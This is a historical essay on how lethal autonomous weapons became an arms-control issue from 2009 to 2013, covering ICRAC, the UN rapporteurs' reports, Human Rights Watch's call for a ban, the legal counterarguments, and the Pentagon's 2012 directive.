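# How killer robots became an arms-control issue, 2009 to 2013

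## The weapons in dispute and the scientists who first called for arms control

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Writers at the time also used the terms "fully autonomous weapons", "lethal autonomous robotics" and "killer robots". In early 2009, hardly anyone except a few academics worried about these weapons. On 15 November 2013, the members of a UN arms treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), agreed to discuss them. The CCW restricts particular weapons through protocols, and its members decide by consensus, so one objecting government can stop a proposal.

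In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), Christof Heyns, a South African law professor and the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, noted that the US Department of Defense and the campaign group Human Rights Watch both accepted this definition. He treated autonomy as a matter of degree that depends on people's role in the "loop" of decisions leading to an attack. With a human in the loop, a person orders each attack, as drone crews did. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can override the machine. With humans out of the loop, no person takes part. Supervision from on the loop may be weaker than it seems, because a machine can decide in nanoseconds and its supervisor may have no practical access to the information it used. Heyns considered such a supervisor to be out of the loop in practice.

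International humanitarian law, or the laws of war, limits how armed forces may use any weapon. Under the rule of distinction, attackers must tell combatants from civilians and may not target civilians. Under the rule of proportionality, they may not attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage they seek. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether new weapons are legal, a process called a weapons review. The Martens Clause, a passage in several treaties, appeals to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.

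### Machines at the edge of the definition

As of 2013, Heyns wrote, no state had deployed a robot with full lethal autonomy, but armed forces did have machines that could do part of a human operator's work. Phalanx, a gun system on US cruisers, automatically detects, tracks and fires on anti-ship missiles and aircraft. C-RAM, its counterpart on land, automatically destroys incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Read literally, the definition covers both, since they find their targets and shoot after a crew switches them on. Heyns distinguished automatic machines, which work in a structured and predictable setting, from autonomous ones, which can function in an open and changing setting and may therefore act unpredictably. That distinction could exclude the two guns, though he did not apply it to them.

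Even a machine with a very narrow task can misidentify objects. In *Military Robots and Just War Theory*, Asaro (2010) described two incidents in 2003 when US Patriot missile defences, running in automatic mode, took friendly aircraft for incoming missiles and destroyed them. One was a British Tornado, the other an American F-18.

Harpy, an Israeli drone, is harder to classify. Its makers designed it to detect, attack and destroy radar emitters, and Heyns described it as a "fire-and-forget" autonomous weapon. Philip Alston, Heyns's predecessor in the same UN post, had listed it in his 2010 report to the United Nations among weapons for which a human chooses the target and fires. Their disagreement over a weapon already in service lends some support to Alston's complaint that armed forces, industry and academics had no common definition of "autonomous".

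South Korea began testing the Samsung sentry robot on guard duty in the demilitarised zone in July 2010. Heat and motion detectors and pattern-recognition software picked out possible intruders, and an operator in a command centre looked and listened through the robot's cameras and microphones before deciding whether to fire its machine gun. According to media accounts that Alston cited, the robot could also be set to fire on its own. Israel had mounted remote-controlled machine guns on watchtowers along its border with Gaza from about 2007. Soldiers also decided whether to shoot these guns, but future plans included a "closed loop" with no human intervention in identifying, targeting and killing.

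Taranis, a British prototype of a jet-propelled combat drone, could search for, identify and locate enemies by itself, but could engage a target only when mission command authorised it. It could also defend itself against enemy aircraft. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* groups it with the American X-47B and the French nEUROn as a test of autonomy in the air, where there is less clutter than on the ground. It also explains that armed forces wanted to do without a control link because an enemy can disrupt or capture the link, the signal can give away the aircraft's position, and every command arrives with some delay.

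American planning documents pointed the same way. Alston's figures, which he took from US government reports, show fewer than 50 US unmanned aircraft systems in 2000 and over 6,000 in 2008, and an increase in unmanned ground vehicles from under 100 in 2001 to nearly 4,400 by 2007. People still decided when these machines fired. But the US Air Force, in a flight plan for the years 2009 to 2047, expected machines to answer a threat with lethal force within micro- or nanoseconds, while people moved from "in the loop" to "on the loop" and monitored the execution of certain decisions. The Department of Defense was more careful in its own roadmap for 2009 to 2034. It expected that for a significant period the decision to pull the trigger would not be fully automatic, and probably not until it had resolved the legal and safety concerns and those about rules of engagement. This was a postponement,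 with conditions, and the department listed offensive operations and armed assault among the future uses of fully automated weapons. (Not every plan survived. British Pugwash's *Armed robots and military nanotechnology* (2010), a note of a talk in London, records that some of the more ambitious US schemes had already ended in cancellation.)

Sparrow's *Predators or Plowshares* (2009) gave reasons to doubt that human operators would stay in control. Satellite links are an obvious target, so a weapon that can fight on without them has an advantage. A weapon that waits for a human is also limited by human reflexes. Sparrow argued that once unmanned systems win most of their encounters with manned ones, states at war will have to field autonomous weapons or accept a severe disadvantage. Saving on personnel is another incentive for autonomy. Research that Alston cited found that operators' performance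 fell by half on average when they controlled even two aircraft at once, and Asaro expected engineers to respond to such overload by proposing to remove the operator.

### Four academics and a mission statement

The first people to organise against these weapons came from different fields. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, had worked on robot learning and navigation for about fifteen years before turning to the ethics of using robots in 2005. The university's *Shaping international policy and stimulating international public debate on Autonomous Weapons Systems* dates his press campaign from an opinion piece in *The Guardian* in August 2007. The university wrote this account to show the effect of its research, and it is accordingly generous. Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at Dortmund, had done research for disarmament for 25 years. In *Uninhabited Systems and Arms Control*,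 Altmann (2010) traced his interest to his studies of military microsystems and nanotechnology, in which he had already recommended limits on uninhabited vehicles.

The philosopher Peter Asaro was invited to write about robot ethics because he had made a documentary about emotional robots. He then found that military applications drew by far the most funding in robotics. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, found the same while writing about robot pets, as he recounted in *The Ethical Challenges of Military Robots* (2010). Sparrow later wrote "Killer Robots", a paper on whether anyone could be held responsible for a death that such a machine caused. By the spring of 2009 he had lost patience with the literature in his own field, ethics, because most of it ended by calling for more ethical debate rather than for arms control.

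According to *Armed military robots* (Altmann, Asaro and colleagues, 2013), the four read one another's papers, discovered that they shared concerns about military plans for armed unmanned systems, and met in Sheffield in September 2009, one of them by electronic link. Autonomous weapons had been appearing in the roadmaps of all the US forces since the early 2000s, but governments had not discussed them internationally. The meeting lasted two days, according to Moral Machines' *Is an International Treaty needed to limit robotic weaponry* (2009), and it led to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, ICRAC (not to be confused with the ICRC, the International Committee of the Red Cross).

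ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) called on the international community to "urgently commence a discussion about an arms control regime". It proposed five matters to consider, starting with the potential of these systems to lower the threshold of armed conflict.

Next they listed a ban on developing, deploying and using armed autonomous unmanned systems, and added the text's only unqualified moral claim, that "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people".

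The third item concerns weapons with a "man in the loop", that is, ordinary armed drones. The founders wanted to limit their range, the weapons they carry, and their deployment in postures that threaten other states. Sparrow had proposed much the same a few months earlier. He wanted to restrict range and mission length or, failing that, to keep armed unmanned systems a certain distance from other nations' territory in peacetime. At the very least, he wanted to cap the destructive power of long-range systems.

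The fourth proposal was a ban on arming unmanned systems with nuclear weapons. The US Air Force's planners had themselves warned that a nuclear strike by unmanned aircraft might become technically feasible before anyone had developed the safeguards. The last was a ban on robot space weapons. Asaro wanted to ban weapons in space because the debris from a few destroyed satellites could set off a chain of collisions and wreck most of the others.

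A prohibition was therefore up for discussion from the start, three years before the large campaign groups asked for one. Heyns later wrote that ICRAC's founders had formed it to promote a ban on autonomous weapons. That is roughly right, but much of the statement deals with remotely controlled drones, and the founders did not all press equally hard for a ban. Asaro wanted an international ban on all autonomous lethal systems. Altmann asked for an explicit legal requirement that a human make every decision to release a weapon. Sparrow thought that the United States and Israel would accept no restrictions until their rivals caught up, and preferred to begin with bilateral or regional agreements. All four could still sign a request for talks. When 87 countries attended the CCW's first meeting on the subject in May 2014, Sharkey declared the first part of the mission complete in *ICRAC celebrates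 successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission* (2014).

### Two arguments about peace

ICRAC's founders doubted that computers could apply distinction and proportionality, and they worried about an accountability gap, in which nobody could fairly be held responsible for an unlawful killing by a machine. Their early documents give at least as much space to two other arguments, which are about whether wars start rather than how armies fight them.

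Altmann's argument is about stability between armed states. Arms-control specialists use "stability" in two senses, according to an essay published by ICRAC. An arms race is unstable when each side's new weapons lead the other to respond in kind, without any check. A crisis is unstable when there are strong incentives to attack quickly. Altmann wanted to prevent an unconstrained global arms race, and he also thought that autonomous systems would create many new ways for war to start by accident, possibly escalating to nuclear war.

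Sparrow described how such an accident might happen. Unmanned vehicles can stay out far longer than crewed ones, so a state could keep an armed force permanently just outside a rival's airspace or waters. An attack from there would leave the rival very little time to find out whether it was under attack, and would press it to mobilise on thin evidence. The rival might send its own machines to shadow the first group, ready to destroy it. A collision or a misread manoeuvre could then start a war. If the machines on both sides also decide when to open fire, shooting could begin before anyone on either side has chosen it.

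Altmann also warned that armed uninhabited vehicles could weaken existing treaties. States that used them to carry nuclear weapons would undermine the agreements that reduced nuclear forces, such as the INF Treaty between Washington and Moscow. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe covers tanks, armoured combat vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. A small armed ground robot might fit none of its definitions, and governments could disagree over which drones count as aircraft.

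Altmann said the treaty problem arises with armed uninhabited vehicles "autonomous or not", and most of Sparrow's scenario also works with remotely piloted machines. The stability argument therefore supports the mission statement's limits on drones about as strongly as it supports a ban on autonomous weapons. Sparrow conceded that the argument also faces a practical difficulty. Two weapons with the same engines, sensors and armament may differ only in their software, which engineers can develop and test in simulation, where no inspector would see it. He took this as a reason to negotiate early.

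The other argument is that such weapons make war easier to start. Asaro made it in his 2008 paper "How Just Could a Robot War Be?", which both Alston and Heyns cite. Heyns argued that people hold back from war because they do not want to die, to lose those they love, or to kill. These concerns weigh less on a state that sends machines. Its commanders may use machines where they would have hesitated to send soldiers, and its public may lose interest, so that the use of force becomes largely a financial or diplomatic question. Heyns also disputed the claim that unmanned systems are simply a cheaper alternative to "boots on the ground", because where there is not enough support for an invasion, the true alternative may be to use no force.

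Sparrow and Asaro both pointed to American drone strikes in Pakistan as evidence. Asaro argued that without drones, the United States would have had to get Pakistan's open consent, extend the Afghan war across the border, commit an act of war against Pakistan's sovereignty, or risk losing pilots and commandos in covert raids. The argument is reasonable, but these drones had a person in the loop, and nobody can know for certain what the United States would have done without them.

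Asaro had already discussed an obvious objection in 2008. Armour, smart bombs and high-altitude bombing all save the lives of the soldiers who use them, and so make war less of a burden at home. If that is a reason to reject a weapon, states should not develop any military technology that makes war less brutal or, through greater accuracy, less deadly. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Peter Mario Asaro*, he concluded in the 2008 paper that robot soldiers were neither completely acceptable nor completely unacceptable under just war theory, the philosophical tradition on when and how one may fight.

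Heyns rejected the objection in paragraphs 59 to 61 of his report. He first distinguished reducing the danger to soldiers from eliminating it. He argued that a side whose fighters face no danger, and which loses nothing but money, is no longer a participant in the conflict in the ordinary sense, and one may ask whether this is still war or one-sided killing. He then argued that even if robots reduced the deaths in each conflict, total deaths could rise. If robots halved the casualties of a typical war but tripled the number of wars, total deaths would rise by half.

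The second part seems sounder to me because it answers the objection in the same terms, lives saved, though Heyns did not estimate how many more wars there would be. The first part distinguishes soldiers who are exposed to danger from those who are not, and a drone pilot in Nevada is already not exposed. Heyns partly admitted this when he wrote that autonomous weapons take the problems of drones and high-altitude airstrikes to their "factual and legal extreme".

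### Two calls without an answer

ICRAC held its first large meeting in Berlin in the autumn of 2010, under the title "Arms Control for Robots". Roboticists, philosophers, lawyers, arms-control specialists and members of the military received invitations. Sharkey told Gibson, in *Humans versus robots*, that the founders were dissatisfied at the lack of international discussion and wanted "to get the ball rolling". (Altmann and colleagues date the workshop to September, while ICRAC gives October for the endorsement of its statement.)

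The Berlin Statement went well beyond the text from Sheffield, which had listed a prohibition only as something to consider. Its signatories held that an arms-control regime should prohibit the further development, acquisition, deployment and use of armed autonomous robot weapons, and they kept the bans on robotic space weapons and on arming new kinds of unmanned systems with nuclear weapons. They also wanted to restrict the range, payload, endurance and number of remotely operated vehicles, and to restrict weaponised systems below a minimum size. They wrote that at least one human being must be personally responsible and legally accountable for any decision to use force.

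A long note to the statement allows for possible exceptions where the use of automation in weapons "has long been customary", or where there is a compelling case that it protects human life from immediate threats. Phalanx and C-RAM would presumably qualify. But the signatories rejected military necessity as a reason for letting robots decide on violence to defend themselves and beat their opponents. They welcomed any loss of effectiveness the principle caused in armed robots, especially against each other.

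The participants adopted the text by majority vote. Some disagreed with details and some with the underlying ethics, policy and political strategy, while others could not vote or sign because of the institutions they worked for. Twenty-one people signed individually. In a press statement, Sharkey admitted that the participants had not agreed on all of the issues. The Register's *Fruitcake profs demand strict curbs on killer robots* reprinted the statement and openly mocked it. Most governments said little. When asked in 2010 what response ICRAC had received from them, Altmann answered, "not many up to now".

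In the same year, Alston raised the subject within the United Nations, which the academics were trying to reach, in a report to the General Assembly. He later said Sharkey's work had influenced the report. Alston wrote that human rights bodies had almost entirely failed to examine the subject, and he asked the Secretary-General to convene a group of military and civilian representatives of states, human rights and humanitarian lawyers, philosophers, scientists and developers. The group was to consider safety standards at least as good as those for comparable manned weapons, reliability tests before deployment, and recording systems that would let investigators reconstruct an unlawful killing. It could also address "whether lethal force should ever be permitted to be fully automated".

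Alston asked for less than the Berlin signatories did. He left the question of a ban open and hoped that good design might even improve compliance with the law. Heyns, his successor, urged Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon to convene the group, as The Express Tribune reported, but was still repeating the proposal in April 2013. Article 36, a British campaign group, reports in *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* that states first discussed fully autonomous weapons in an international forum on 30 May 2013.

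## The case for a ban or a moratorium, and the replies

On 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch (2012) released *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. The organisation wanted governments to agree a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons before anyone had them in use. In his report of 9 April 2013, which states discussed on 30 May, Heyns asked for a moratorium, which suspends specified activities until states agree on an international framework. Most of the arguments are the same in both reports, and Heyns cites Human Rights Watch several times.

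He also cites the main replies, which came from American lawyers. Schmitt (2013), of the US Naval War College, answered Human Rights Watch directly in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, calling much of *Losing Humanity* "either counter-factual or counter-normative", meaning wrong about the technology or wrong about the law. Anderson and Waxman (2012), both law professors, had argued against prohibitory treaties before either work appeared, in an April 2012 draft of *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers*. Policy Review (2012) did not print the essay until 1 December.

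### Telling soldiers from civilians

Human Rights Watch argued that a fully autonomous weapon could not tell soldiers from civilians, especially when fighters wear no uniform. In such wars, a soldier has to judge what people intend. *Losing Humanity* describes a frightened mother who runs after her two children and shouts at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier can see that she is afraid and that the children are playing, but a machine might detect one person running towards it and two people carrying weapons.

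Sharkey had been making this argument for years. In 2008 he wrote that a robot's sensors might show that something was a human being, but not much more, and that nobody had a definition of "civilian" that a programmer could turn into code. The law is little help, because civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Heyns added that it would be difficult for a robot to tell whether a soldier was surrendering or too badly wounded to go on fighting.

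Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought that engineers could build the laws of war into robots. His "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast, is a separate piece of software between the weapon and the part of the robot that proposes actions. It checks each proposal to fire against prohibitions from the laws of war and obligations from the mission's orders and rules of engagement. The robot may fire only if no prohibition applies and some obligation requires it to. The software also compares the available weapons and firing positions to find the combination that would harm civilians least.

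This would make a robot obedient, but Sharkey's objection was about whether it could recognize civilians. The governor relies on data from the sensors and their software, so a rule against shooting civilians will not protect the mother if the robot has classified her as an attacker.

A better reply, which Heyns accepted, is that a robot can wait before shooting. A soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a fighter may shoot at once out of an instinct to survive, while a robot can move closer and hold its fire until someone shoots at it. It also would not act out of panic, revenge or prejudice. But a good part of this advantage comes from having nobody on the spot to be killed, which is also true of a remotely controlled robot, so the argument supports unmanned weapons at least as much as autonomous ones.

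Schmitt gave examples of people who misread good information. In 1988 the computers of the USS Vincennes correctly showed that an Iranian airliner was climbing. The crew believed that it was descending to attack, and shot it down. In 1994 American F-15 pilots made a close visual pass of two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, took them for Iraqi ones and destroyed them. (The Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 are examples on the other side.)

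His main objection was that the law distinguishes weapons that are unlawful in themselves, such as biological weapons, from unlawful uses of lawful weapons, such as shooting a civilian with a rifle. Iraq's Scud missiles in 1991 were too inaccurate to fire lawfully at cities, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert. By the same reasoning, an autonomous weapon with no ability to recognise civilians could be lawful against a tank formation in remote desert, or against warships far from shipping routes, provided that its operators could confine it there. A weapon meant for cities would need to distinguish civilians from combatants.

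On the law as it stood, this is a strong answer to the claim that autonomy alone makes a weapon unlawful. It also means that a weapons review would stop little. Schmitt himself wrote that reviews examine the weapon itself, not its use in particular circumstances, and he doubted that they would block autonomous weapons as a class. Protecting civilians would then depend on commanders confining weapons that discriminate poorly to places away from civilians, such as the desert.

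Where civilians are present, an attacker may doubt whether a person is a lawful target. The law forbids an attack when that doubt would make a reasonable attacker in the same circumstances hesitate. Schmitt thought that software could estimate the likelihood that a person was a lawful target, lowering it for a child and raising it for someone launching a missile. It would be harder to set the level of doubt at which the machine must hold its fire, since more doubt is acceptable during heavy fighting than on a quiet battlefield. He left that setting to human operators.

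Scholars still dispute the comparison between people and machines. Kevin Jon Heller, who defends the potential of these weapons, returns to it in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) and doubts that he and his critics will ever agree. Two of those critics, Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, call their disagreements with him substantial in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025).

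### Weighing civilian harm against military advantage

Even an attack on a lawful target must be proportionate. Human Rights Watch argued that this test requires "more than a balancing of quantitative data" and that nobody could program a robot to duplicate the human judgement involved. Heyns noted that military lawyers explain the rule using the standards of common sense, good faith and the reasonable military commander. He wrote that it remained to be seen whether anyone could translate these into a computer program.

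Schmitt considered the two sides of the balance, civilian harm and military advantage, separately. Armed forces already estimate civilian harm with a procedure that considers a weapon's precision and blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the probability that people are inside them. A machine could do this about as well. Military advantage is harder to judge because it depends on the state of the war. An attack that destroys a command post and kills five civilians brings more advantage early in a conflict than when the enemy is close to defeat. Schmitt thought machines were unlikely to be able to make robust assessments of this kind in the near future.

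His solution was to have a person make the judgement beforehand. Operators would set a very conservative limit on the civilian harm allowed in destroying a tank. The machine could then raise the limit by programmed steps, for instance if it found a concentration of tanks instead of a single one, or adjust it according to whether the tank was heading towards the front or away from it. Operators would revise the limit as the war went on.

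Anderson and Waxman described the calculation more simply, as measuring the expected civilian harm and the military advantage, subtracting the advantage from the harm, and not attacking if the result exceeds some standard of "excessive". They admitted that this meant comparing "apples and oranges" and that no accepted formula settles particular cases.

Schmitt conceded more to Human Rights Watch than he acknowledged. Under his proposal, the machine applies a value that a person has assigned to a target, and that value is only as good as the person's knowledge when the mission began. This may be no worse than an ordinary order if the flight lasts twenty minutes, but that is much more doubtful if the machine patrols for weeks, because, as Heyns wrote, the value of a target is constantly changing.

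Schmitt relied still more on another rule. Attackers must choose the means likely to do civilians the least harm, if they lose no military advantage by it. A commander could therefore not lawfully send an autonomous weapon where a system under human control would achieve the same result with less harm to civilians and no significant risk to its operator. Schmitt called this requirement the key to the controversy. Anderson and Waxman, however, understood the US military to regard the choice of the most discriminating weapon as humanitarian policy and not as law. If they were right, a leading developer of the technology did not consider itself legally bound by the safeguard that Schmitt valued most. (Heyns mentioned the opposite possibility, that states might be obliged to use robots if robots complied with the law better than soldiers.)

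### The two cases in paragraph 74

Human Rights Watch concluded that fully autonomous weapons "would appear to be incapable" of abiding by key principles of the law. Heyns wrote in paragraph 74 that they would probably meet the standards in some cases but not others. He compared a weapon that operates on a traditional battlefield and can only return fire with one that must distinguish a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a combatant in plain clothes.

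Where an autonomous weapon is used matters as much as how it is programmed. On the traditional battlefield, the target identifies himself by shooting, so the machine doesn't have to interpret his intentions. Anderson and Waxman imagined a weapon, built in China, Russia or elsewhere, that attacks only targets that are firing and that it has positively identified as hostile, but takes no account of civilians nearby. They expected the United States to consider such a weapon illegal. On a battlefield without civilians, the same defect would do little harm. Even there, the machine would have to stop attacking when the man who fired drops his rifle and raises his hands, which Heyns had listed among the things that would be difficult for robots.

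When a man carrying a piece of metal has not fired and wears no uniform, there is almost no evidence of whether he is a fighter. That depends on his conduct and purpose. A better sensor might establish that the object is a pipe and not a rifle, but a man with a pipe may still be a fighter, and a man with a rifle may be guarding his house.

Heyns, like Schmitt, thought legality depended on the task and the place, so he could not adopt Human Rights Watch's general conclusion about the laws of war. He asked whether it might be possible to sort situations into permitted and prohibited ones, and noted a suggestion that commanders should at first make the proportionality judgement themselves. But he put the burden of proof on those who wanted to deploy the weapons and required "considerable proof" for each use. Schmitt, by contrast, thought a ban was unjustified while nobody could rule out a benefit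 to civilians.

### Who answers for an unlawful killing

Both documents also raise the accountability gap, which Sparrow had described in his 2007 paper "Killer Robots". He argued that an army can fight justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender, and asked who would be responsible.

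The programmers may have warned the army that the machine would sometimes attack the wrong people, in which case the army accepted the risk. The more a machine learns and chooses for itself, the less its programmers can predict or control what it does. Sparrow compared them with parents, whom we do not blame for what their children do after the children leave home. The commander might be blamed instead, since officers already answer for shells that go astray, but an officer chooses where to aim a shell. If the machine chooses its own targets, the commander's order explains less and less of what happened, and it becomes unfair to punish him for it. Only the machine is left to blame, and Sparrow could not see how anyone could punish a thing that cannot suffer. He concluded that using such weapons in war would be unethical.

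Human Rights Watch likewise found "no fair and effective way to assign legal responsibility". Schmitt called this a false premise, arguing that whoever programs a machine to commit war crimes is accountable for them. In his view, an operator who sends a machine that cannot recognise civilians into an area where civilians and fighters mix commits the crime of indiscriminate attack, and a commander who orders it commits the same crime. Superiors who know and do nothing are also liable.

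He was right about these cases, and they may well be the most common, but in each of them a person has done something wrong before the machine fires. In the case of Sparrow's aircraft, the programmers and the commander may all have been careful. Schmitt would presumably treat its attack as a malfunction, like a missile losing guidance, and the law does not require that someone be to blame for every malfunction. The disagreement is therefore about whether a machine that selects its own targets is still enough like a missile to be treated the same way. Heyns also saw a practical difficulty. Commanders are liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about, but they may not understand a robot's programming well enough for anyone to say what they should have known.

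He was also sceptical of civil suits against manufacturers. Product liability law was largely untested on robots, and the victims would have to sue from a foreign country, often without money. If every candidate for responsibility proved unsuitable, he wrote, the weapon should count as unlawful. But he thought there might be remedies:

- States could assign responsibility in advance, as a condition of using the weapon.
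- They could require recording devices, and a review of all the footage after every lethal use, whatever the status of the person killed.
- They could split responsibility among several people, amend the rules on command responsibility, or put more weight on the responsibility of the state.

Alston had also asked for recording systems, and machines might record events more reliably than soldiers report them. Anderson and Waxman expected courts to demand the code and the methods behind a machine's estimates, which would open to scrutiny a judgement that commanders had previously made at their own discretion. Such evidence does not identify a guilty person when everyone has acted with care. Assigning responsibility in advance at least establishes who will be held responsible, and it answers part of Sparrow's complaint about fairness, since an officer who has accepted the risk beforehand has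 less reason to object to the blame.

### Whether a machine may decide to kill at all

Heyns then supposed that robots could comply with the laws of war and that somebody could prove they save lives on average. He asked whether it might still be "inherently wrong" to let machines decide whom to kill and when. If so, he wrote, no other consideration could justify deploying them, however competent they were.

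Better technology could answer the arguments about distinction and proportionality, because they rest on predictions about what machines will fail to do. If a machine recognised surrender more reliably than a soldier does, the prediction would be wrong and the objection would fail. Heyns's argument from principle is harder to answer this way, because it holds that machines should not have power over life and death since they "lack morality and mortality". It also covers enemy soldiers, who are lawful targets and so are not protected by the other two rules. Heyns argues that a human being somewhere has to take the decision and bear the burden of each life lost, and that delegating the decision removes a moment of deliberation in which someone might hold back. Soldiers can be depraved, but they sometimes show more mercy than the law demands, which a machine built to meet the legal minimum would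 never do.

Heyns drew part of this from Asaro, who argued that the laws of war implicitly require a human decision to use lethal force. If so, a killing decided by a machine is always arbitrary, even when the target is lawful. Anderson replied in Opinio Juris' *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013) that he found this reading thoughtful and creative but was not persuaded that it described existing law. Heyns's own textual support is thin. He cited a Hague Convention requirement that combatants be "commanded by a person", which an officer who launches a robot would seem to satisfy.

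The Martens Clause gives the argument a firmer legal basis. Human Rights Watch wanted weapons reviews to apply it and thought that full autonomy might violate it. Heyns read its "principle of humanity" as a reason to keep humans in the decision. Schmitt answered that the clause, by its own terms, applies only to cases that treaties do not cover, and that treaties now cover weapons thoroughly. He thought it exceptionally unlikely that a future weapon would violate the clause without breaking any other rule. But the treaties he listed, on incendiary weapons, mines and cluster munitions, restrict what a weapon does to its victims or where armies may use it. None of them specifies who must decide to attack, so they may leave the kind of gap the clause was written to fill.

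If robots really did save lives, keeping to the principle that a human must make the decision to kill would mean more deaths. Anderson and Waxman thought the principle hard to debate because one either accepts it or does not. It is also hard to say where the human decision lies. By Heyns's own account, people would remain in a "wider loop", in which they program the goals and activate the machine. A defender of autonomous weapons can say that this was the human decision to kill. To answer that, Heyns has to require a human decision about each target, which would also rule out a robot that only returns fire, even though such a robot might satisfy the laws of war.

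### A treaty or a pause

The remedies differ in form and scope. Human Rights Watch wanted a binding international prohibition on the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. Heyns asked the Human Rights Council to call on all states to declare national moratoria on "at least" testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use. His list omits development. Elsewhere in the report he wrote that the freedom of scientific study was a powerful reason not to regulate research and development, so the omission was probably deliberate. However, a moratorium on testing would still limit development, because engineers need to test what they develop.

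Each state can declare its own moratorium without negotiations, and it would last until states agreed on a framework. A state could also presumably withdraw its declaration more easily than leave a treaty. In the meantime, Heyns wanted the High Commissioner for Human Rights to convene a high-level panel, a stronger version of the expert group that Alston had proposed in 2010. The panel, which could have recommended a ban, was to publish a report within a year, taking stock of the technology, assessing the existing law and proposing a framework.

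Schmitt considered a ban premature because nobody yet understood the weapons' dangers or their uses. He wrote that the only recent ban on a weapon before its use was the one on permanently blinding lasers, and that states gave up little by accepting it because temporarily blinding lasers would generally serve the same purpose. Heyns accepted that little is known about a technology before it exists, but pointed out that once it does, vested interests may prevent control. Anderson and Waxman agreed with Heyns about timing and called the wait-and-see position "short-sighted and mistaken". But they wanted the United States to shape international norms before others settled on a prohibition. In their 2013 revision they proposed codes of conduct that would develop gradually.

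They thought a treaty would be unworkable because autonomy would arrive in small steps. A scout robot that protects peacekeepers from snipers might at first only alert an operator, who decides whether to shoot. In the next version, the robot would attack unless the operator vetoed it. If an enemy then learned to jam the radio link, the designers would remove it, and the operator could no longer veto an attack. Such gradual changes make a prohibition hard to draft, but a treaty could still require a human decision before each attack, which would rule out the second version. Heyns's moratoria would also have had to specify which weapons they covered.

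Whether a ban was premature depended partly on how far off the weapons were. In 2012 Human Rights Watch cited experts who expected full autonomy in 20 to 30 years, and noted that some thought it would come sooner. Schmitt wrote that no such weapons had gone beyond the design stage. But Anderson and Waxman, in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, counted Patriot, Phalanx and Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, as autonomous weapons already in limited defensive use. In *Advancing the Debate* (2014), Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic still maintained that fully autonomous weapons did not exist.

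In December 2025, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, described autonomous weapons as "being developed and deployed". On that evidence, the forecast put their arrival at least seven years too late. The article also argues that critics define the weapons too broadly, so the date of arrival depends on which machines one counts.

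## The Pentagon's rules of November 2012

On 21 November 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch released *Losing Humanity*, US Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). It was the first policy on autonomous weapons published by any government. The directive is 15 pages long and mostly sets out which weapons need whose approval, and at what stage.

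### Eighteen months of drafting

The directive took much longer than two days to prepare. Mark Gubrud, a member of ICRAC, wrote in the committee's *US killer robot policy* (September 2013) that the department convened a group of officers and civilians in the spring of 2011, led by Paul Scharre, a policy analyst in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. David Ochmanek, a deputy assistant secretary, said that the work had taken 18 months and involved the Joint Staff, the acquisitions office, the general counsel, the armed services and researchers. According to Industrial Robot's *DoD issues new directive on use of autonomous drones* (2013), he denied any connection with the Human Rights Watch report.

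The dates support him on the directive's content. Somebody might still have hurried the signature, but there is no evidence of it. In *Terminating the Terminator*, the ethicist Wendell Wallach (2013) accepted that timing might be the only link between the two documents, but he still read the directive as an effort to calm the public and block restrictions. The Pentagon could have had that motive without *Losing Humanity*, because Sharkey had been writing in the press since 2007 and Alston had reported to the General Assembly before the drafting group met.

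From what is known of their motives, the drafters were responding more to uncertainty inside the department. Gubrud describes a meeting in 2003 at which senior Navy and Pentagon lawyers objected to autonomous weapons because they assumed that robots could not comply with the laws of war. John Canning, a Navy scientist, suggested letting machines attack equipment, including other machines, but normally not people. The directive draws a similar line, though nothing shows that the drafters took it from him. In 2012 an advisory report that Carter had commissioned described "material obstacles" within the department to the acceptance of autonomy.

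Gubrud thought the directive was meant to overcome this resistance. Scharre gives a compatible account in his 2018 book, *Army of None*, where he writes that developers learned from the directive that they were free to use autonomy in familiar ways but would need a review for anything new. Ochmanek said the directive was "out ahead of events" and that no current programme would create an autonomous weapon.

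### Human judgment and the glossary

Paragraph 4.a requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, published in April 2013, asks whether one operator managing a dozen supervised weapons would meet the standard. Frank Kendall, who later had to approve such weapons as the Pentagon's head of acquisition, admitted to Scharre that the department had not defined the phrase. He did not know whether a person should intervene in the firing itself or only accept the rules a machine uses to identify something as hostile.

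Other, more concrete clauses require the weapon to work against an enemy who adapts to it and to finish an attack within the time its commander intended. If it cannot finish in time, it must stop or request input from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and switch functions on and off. Those who authorise or operate the weapon remain bound by the laws of war.

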